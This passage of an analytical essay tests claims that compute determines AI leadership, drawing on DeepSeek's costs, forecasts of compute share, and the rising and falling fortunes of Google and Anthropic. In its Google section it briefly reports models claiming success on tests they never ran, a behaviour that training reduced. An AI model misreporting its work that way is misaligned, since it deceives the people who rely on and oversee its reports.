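The original R1 paper gave no figure for compute. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek left it out deliberately, because the number would show that the company had more GPUs than it had suggested. That accusation fits poorly with their explanation, in the same article, that R1 succeeded quickly because reasoning training could produce large gains from relatively little compute.

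DeepSeek disclosed the cost that September, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published the work in *Nature* with a supplement on training costs. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) itemises them:

- R1-Zero, a first version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, took 512 H800s about 198 hours.
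- R1 took the same chips about 80 hours.
- Preparing the example answers took 5,000 chip-hours.

That makes 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, on top of the cost of V3. In early 2025 Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million. It had to guess how many answers the model generated at each step, and said this was its largest source of uncertainty.

If DeepSeek's disclosure is accurate, the alleged motive makes little sense, because R1 used a quarter as many chips as V3 and publishing the number would not have revealed any hidden chips. DeepSeek is the only source for the number, but Epoch AI's independent estimate was also far too small to require tens of thousands of chips. SemiAnalysis's broader complaint about missing research costs is still valid, because DeepSeek tested the method on a smaller model using A100s and left those hours out of the total.

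### Two forecasts about cost and the gap

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that readers should not "be shocked" if costs fell another fivefold by the end of the year. By July, OpenAI had cut the price of its flagship reasoning model by 80%, or fivefold. But a price can also fall because the seller accepts a smaller profit. DeepSeek had charged users about $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI had charged $60 for o1, and Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's markup.

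In June 2026, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) calculated in SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that V4-Pro cost as little as $0.156 per million output tokens to run on Nvidia's GB300 systems. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had sold R1 at cost, so R1's price can stand in for its cost. On that basis, the cost fell 14-fold in 17 months, even though V4-Pro is a better model. A steady decline at that rate would have reached fivefold in about December 2025, so the forecast looks about right. The comparison is generous, though, because it sets a retail price against the best result on hardware that Chinese labs struggle to obtain. Much of the decline came from software. In the six weeks after V4's release, better code alone raised the output of one Nvidia chip by about 70% for the same power.

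The firm also expected followers to take longer to match each new capability as the leaders learned to put more compute into reasoning. DeepSeek's record shows no clear sign of this. R1 arrived four months after o1, and Epoch AI judged at the time that DeepSeek was about six months behind overall. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the lab put its lag on reasoning tests at three to six months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* suggests that the real gap is wider, and Weijin cites an average of about seven months for Chinese models since 2023. These estimates are too rough to rule out some widening, but they don't show the marked increase the firm's argument implied.

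### What held DeepSeek back?

V4 came 16 months after V3, a long gap in this field, and SemiAnalysis has consistently blamed the delay on scarce compute. Zhou and colleagues showed that DeepSeek economised on inference by handling many users' requests together on each chip, which lowers costs but slows replies, and by limiting how much text the model could consider at once. Users had to wait many seconds for a reply, and many moved to other companies that hosted the same models. Zhou and colleagues thought DeepSeek did this deliberately to save chips for research. They also wrote that export controls had hurt Chinese labs' ability to serve models more than their ability to train them, which weakens the case that a chip shortage delayed V4.

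When DeepSeek released V4, the company itself said that a lack of high-end compute limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle, and that prices should fall once Huawei shipped more systems. In October 2026, Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and would probably rely mainly on Huawei's chips by 2027 or 2028.

ChinaTalk describes a more complicated history. DeepSeek suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and its staff disagreed about the direction of training. It postponed work on image generation because it was short of compute and cash. It had neglected products that could have brought in revenue, and rivals hired away important researchers. More Nvidia chips would have spared it the difficult move to Huawei, but would not obviously have solved its other problems.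 The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Weijin cites, says the leading labs' main advantage is in data and training environments, especially for models that carry out long tasks.

DeepSeek now uses Huawei's chips to serve a newer model, V4.1 Flash, to large numbers of users, according to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026). Training on them is harder, and ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek plans to train V4's successor, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026).

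## Does the lab with the most compute lead?

DeepSeek came within months of the American leaders with far fewer chips, which counts against Patel's boldest claim, that whoever has the most compute leads. He has made versions of this claim since August 2023, first as an argument about researchers and later as one about money.

### How compute is supposed to bring the lead

*Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) split the field into the "GPU-rich" and the "GPU-poor". A handful of firms, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had more than 20,000 A100s or H100s each. Leading researchers boasted about how many chips they could use and chose employers partly on that basis, and Meta advertised its supply to recruits. Researchers with few chips spent their time fitting models into too little memory or chasing scores on leaderboards that measured almost nothing useful. On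 this account, compute attracted good researchers and let them work on problems that mattered at scale. This is plausible, but Patel and Nishball relied on what they heard around the Bay Area and gave no figures for where researchers went or what they achieved there.

Three years later, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel explained the advantage in terms of revenue. A megawatt of compute costs a lab about $10 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI lost money serving GPT-4, but by mid-2026 the best models earned far more than they cost to run, and Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt.

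A lab with 1,000 megawatts that uses 400 of them for inference, the share Patel considers typical, would take in $20 billion a year if it earned $50 million per megawatt of inference. All its compute would cost $10 billion to $15 billion, so revenue from customers would also cover research and training and leave $5 billion to $10 billion for salaries and more chips. A lab of the same size with a weaker model that earned $20 million per megawatt would make a profit on inference but take in only $8 billion, and investors would have to cover the rest of its compute bill. The first lab could then outbid the second for new capacity. But $50 million is the top of the range. At the $30 million to $40 million that Patel also mentioned, the first lab would take in $12 billion to $16 billion and roughly break even on compute.

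### Most of the compute goes to experiments

Patel estimates that a lab uses about 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the models it will release, and 40% for inference. The final training run uses only a small share. He said Anthropic pre-trained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when it had multiple gigawatts in total. For a lab with two gigawatts, that is a tenth of the chips for a sixth of the year, or less than 2% of its annual compute. Mythos's training run was still large by older standards. In two months, 200 megawatts of H100s using 8-bit arithmetic could do about 24 times as much computation as GPT-4's training run took, and newer chips could do more.

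Labs don't put all their compute into one training run because they struggle to coordinate that many chips, especially across several sites, and because generating more attempts during reinforcement learning doesn't always improve the model. A lab that doubles its number of chips therefore mostly gets more experiments, which its researchers use to test new architectures, mixtures of data, training settings and forms of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones). A better method lets the next 200-megawatt run produce a better model, and a rival with enough compute for the same run may not know which model to train.

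This makes research compute more likely than the largest single run to be the link between chips and leadership. It would also explain why the lab with the biggest model is not always ahead. But the argument includes no measure of the returns to research compute. Doubling the number of experiments may produce far fewer than twice as many useful ideas, and researchers who change jobs take the results with them.

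Industry-wide figures give a rough idea of how much compute and better methods each contribute. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the August interview, said that frontier labs' compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given capability was falling threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the same four- to fivefold trend for the largest training runs, though with little data on closed models after early 2025. Together, the two trends increase effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, raw compute accounts for 56% to 59% of that growth and better methods for the rest.

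Dylan Patel gives methods more credit when discussing the cost of running models. According to Long Yue, he said that Nvidia's move from Hopper chips to the next generation, Blackwell, improved performance about 30-fold in the best configurations, but that total efficiency gains over three years were far larger and came mostly from the models. Neither estimate fully separates the effect of chips from that of methods, because researchers needed chips to find the better methods. Both estimates also describe progress across the industry over time and don't explain why one lab beats another.

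### Will two labs hold most of the world's compute?

Patel forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. The table shows the calculation. The power figures and shares come from the August interview, except for the starting total of 50 gigawatts. We get that by subtracting the additions Patel gave from a world total of 200 gigawatts, which the host proposed and Patel accepted. The last column assumes that each year's new chips do twice as much work per watt as the previous year's, which fits Patel's estimate of a three- to fivefold gain per generation.

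| | World, GW | Two labs' share | Two labs, GW | Work per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | about 50 | about 8% | about 4 | 1 |
| Added in 2026 | 30 | 30% | 9 | 2 |
| Added in 2027 | 50 | 45% | 22.5 | 4 |
| Added in 2028 | 70 | 70–80% | 49–56 | 8 |
| End of 2028 | about 200 | 42–46% | 85–92 | |

The two labs would have less than half of the world's compute measured in watts. Their share rises to between 58% and 64% when chips are weighted by the work they can do, because the labs would own so many of the newest ones. If they took only half of the 2028 additions, their weighted share would be about 45%. Better chips only move the labs' overall share towards their share of the latest generation, so the forecast also requires them to get well over half of what the world adds in 2028.

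Patel had doubts about the 70% to 80% share, which came up when the host tripled each lab's two gigawatts every year to get 54 gigawatts each by the end of 2028. Patel called 100 gigawatts for the pair "a very aggressive goal". To get there, he said, the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, because anyone can already make money at $10 million to $15 million by serving a free Chinese model. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell that much compute.

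Higher compute prices would weaken the cycle that is supposed to fund the compute. At $25 million per megawatt, a lab that uses 40% of its compute for inference needs $62.5 million in revenue per inference megawatt to pay for its whole fleet. At $50 million, it needs $125 million. Older, cheaper contracts would limit the increase for a few years.

His other condition was regulation. If governments or safety concerns keep the best models off the market, revenue per megawatt stalls and the labs can no longer outbid everyone else. State restrictions on data centres and rising interest rates could also slow construction. Some of this caution already looks justified, because slower revenue growth at the leading labs was one reason SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts in November.

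In May 2026, Epoch AI outlined a similar but slightly slower rise in the labs' share of compute. It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. As an illustration, it started from 20% and assumed that the labs' compute would grow a third faster than the world's. They would then have about 47% at the end of 2028 and pass half a few months later. Starting from 15%, they would have 36% at the end of 2028. Patel also counts the servers on which Amazon runs Anthropic's models for its own customers. Epoch AI leaves these out, and they would add roughly a quarter to Anthropic's total. Epoch AI thought that the labs could not keep quadrupling their compute once they had absorbed most of the supply, unless AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

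Even if the forecast comes true, it will be weak evidence that compute produces the lead, since the leaders' revenue pays for the chips.

### Google had the chips

Google is a natural test case, and SemiAnalysis has changed its mind about the company several times. The 2023 essay called it "The Most Compute Rich Firm In The World". Patel and Nishball expected Google to exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold by the end of that year and saw a path to 20-fold by the end of 2024, though they doubted that it would dare to release what it built. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mocked SemiAnalysis for publishing a Google recruiting chart. Patel replied that SemiAnalysis had drawn the chart with data from a Google supplier, as Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4*.

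Google's compute advantage did not quickly put it in the lead. In September 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote that Google's models lagged behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, even though Google had more compute available, because it was still catching up in synthetic data, reinforcement learning and model design. They expected its next model, Gemini 2, to change this. By November 2025 Google had caught up, and in *TPUv7* Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) named Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus as the two best models in the world.

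Nine months later the firm wrote Google off. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, argued that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, was no longer at the frontier and that its odds of getting back there had "dropped to zero". Patel was one of the four authors. They ranked Gemini eighth or ninth and gave several reasons:

- Leading researchers had left, including Jeff Dean, who started Google's programme to design its own AI chips, called TPUs.
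- Google was slow, bureaucratic and timid. DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but could not release it.
- Google was selling compute to its competitors. More than 20% of the TPUs it would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 were going directly to Anthropic, on top of hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rented.

The forecast held for 82 days. On 30 September, Gemini 4 Argon tied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of model capability, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On 28 October, its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place outright (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

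The lead was narrow. Carbon came first in four of the index's nine tests, trailed Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, and was available only to selected users. After Argon's release, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) had already covered complaints about how the new generation handled real work. Google also lost first place within three weeks. By 18 November its best model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Still, Google had briefly held first place and was now third overall, which is a long way from zero. Ifeng's *Apologise to Gemini, and Please Queue Up* (2026) reports that Patel apologised publicly and that SemiAnalysis later posted a mock apology form on which it had ticked "I didn't read the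 model card".

The firm's diagnosis was better than its forecast. A DeepMind researcher said that some of the problems had been real and that his team had printed the article and kept it on their desks. But SemiAnalysis gave too little weight to a public statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He had told investors on 22 July, two weeks before the article, that the company had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet and was concentrating compute on Gemini 4.

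Google also changed how it trained the model after that run. About 100,000 of its employees use its coding tool every day, and the training team turned the failures they encountered into new exercises. The team also penalised the model heavily for reporting success on tests it had never run. Ifeng reports that on one difficult internal engineering test, the fabrication rate fell from 8% for a baseline model to about 1.5% for Carbon. Compute or better methods could therefore explain Google's recovery, and the company has not published enough to distinguish between these explanations.

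Google's position rose and fell while its chip supply remained enormous, so owning the most compute clearly isn't enough to lead. It is less clear whether DeepMind ever had the most. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of roughly four million H100s in operation. About half went to the cloud business, and some of the rest to services such as recommendations. Epoch AI's best guess gave DeepMind slightly under half of the total, including the cloud chips that run Gemini. That would be just under two million H100 equivalents, against 1.7 million for OpenAI, but the estimates are too rough to show which lab had more.

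A defender of Patel's claim can reasonably answer that the relevant measure is the compute a lab's own researchers can use. The Google case doesn't contradict that version, but it is much harder to test because companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips. It also makes Google's sales more important. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan expected Anthropic to use more TPUs than DeepMind by 2029 (*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, September 2026).

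### Anthropic led first and bought chips later

In March 2026 Patel thought Anthropic had badly misjudged its need for compute. Dario Amodei had held back on contracts because he feared bankruptcy if revenue fell short, while OpenAI signed enormous deals before it had the money for them. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for cloud compute was a little over 40% of OpenAI's.

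Yet Patel acknowledged in the same interview that Anthropic reached the level of capability at which revenue took off before OpenAI did. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025. By August Patel expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to end the year with more than five gigawatts of compute.

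Anthropic took the lead before it acquired most of its compute. Buying late was expensive, and Patel had seen AI labs pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s, a dollar above cost. xAI's part in the deal also suggests that compute alone doesn't put a lab ahead, since xAI had built one of the largest clusters in the world and could make more money by renting it to a competitor. Compute still matters, though. Anthropic already had the equivalent of at least a million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, so its rise shows that a lab can overtake a rival with somewhat more compute.

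### Chinese labs are close with much less

The gap in compute between American and Chinese labs is far wider. Patel said that the leading Chinese labs have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance, which has significantly more, and that Anthropic would have at least 25 to 50 times as much by the end of 2026. He still thought that the Chinese models were not far behind, and that for now the difference in compute "doesn't matter that much". Benchmark results support this to some extent. In late October, Artificial Analysis found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of long office tasks, although Carbon led the overall index.

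Patel's division of a lab's compute suggests how this is possible. A Chinese lab's entire fleet is about as large as the cluster that trained Mythos, so the lab could attempt a final run of similar power if it stopped nearly everything else. It doesn't have gigawatts to use for experiments, but a follower needs fewer experiments because it can learn from what the leaders publish and sell. The real gap may also be wider than it looks. Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models, so outsiders can't compare Chinese models with the best American ones.

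He expects compute to matter more once AI systems do much of the research themselves, because labs could then turn more of their compute directly into better models. That would heavily favour the Americans, since he expects China to have at most 30 of the world's 200 gigawatts in 2028, much of it in weaker chips.
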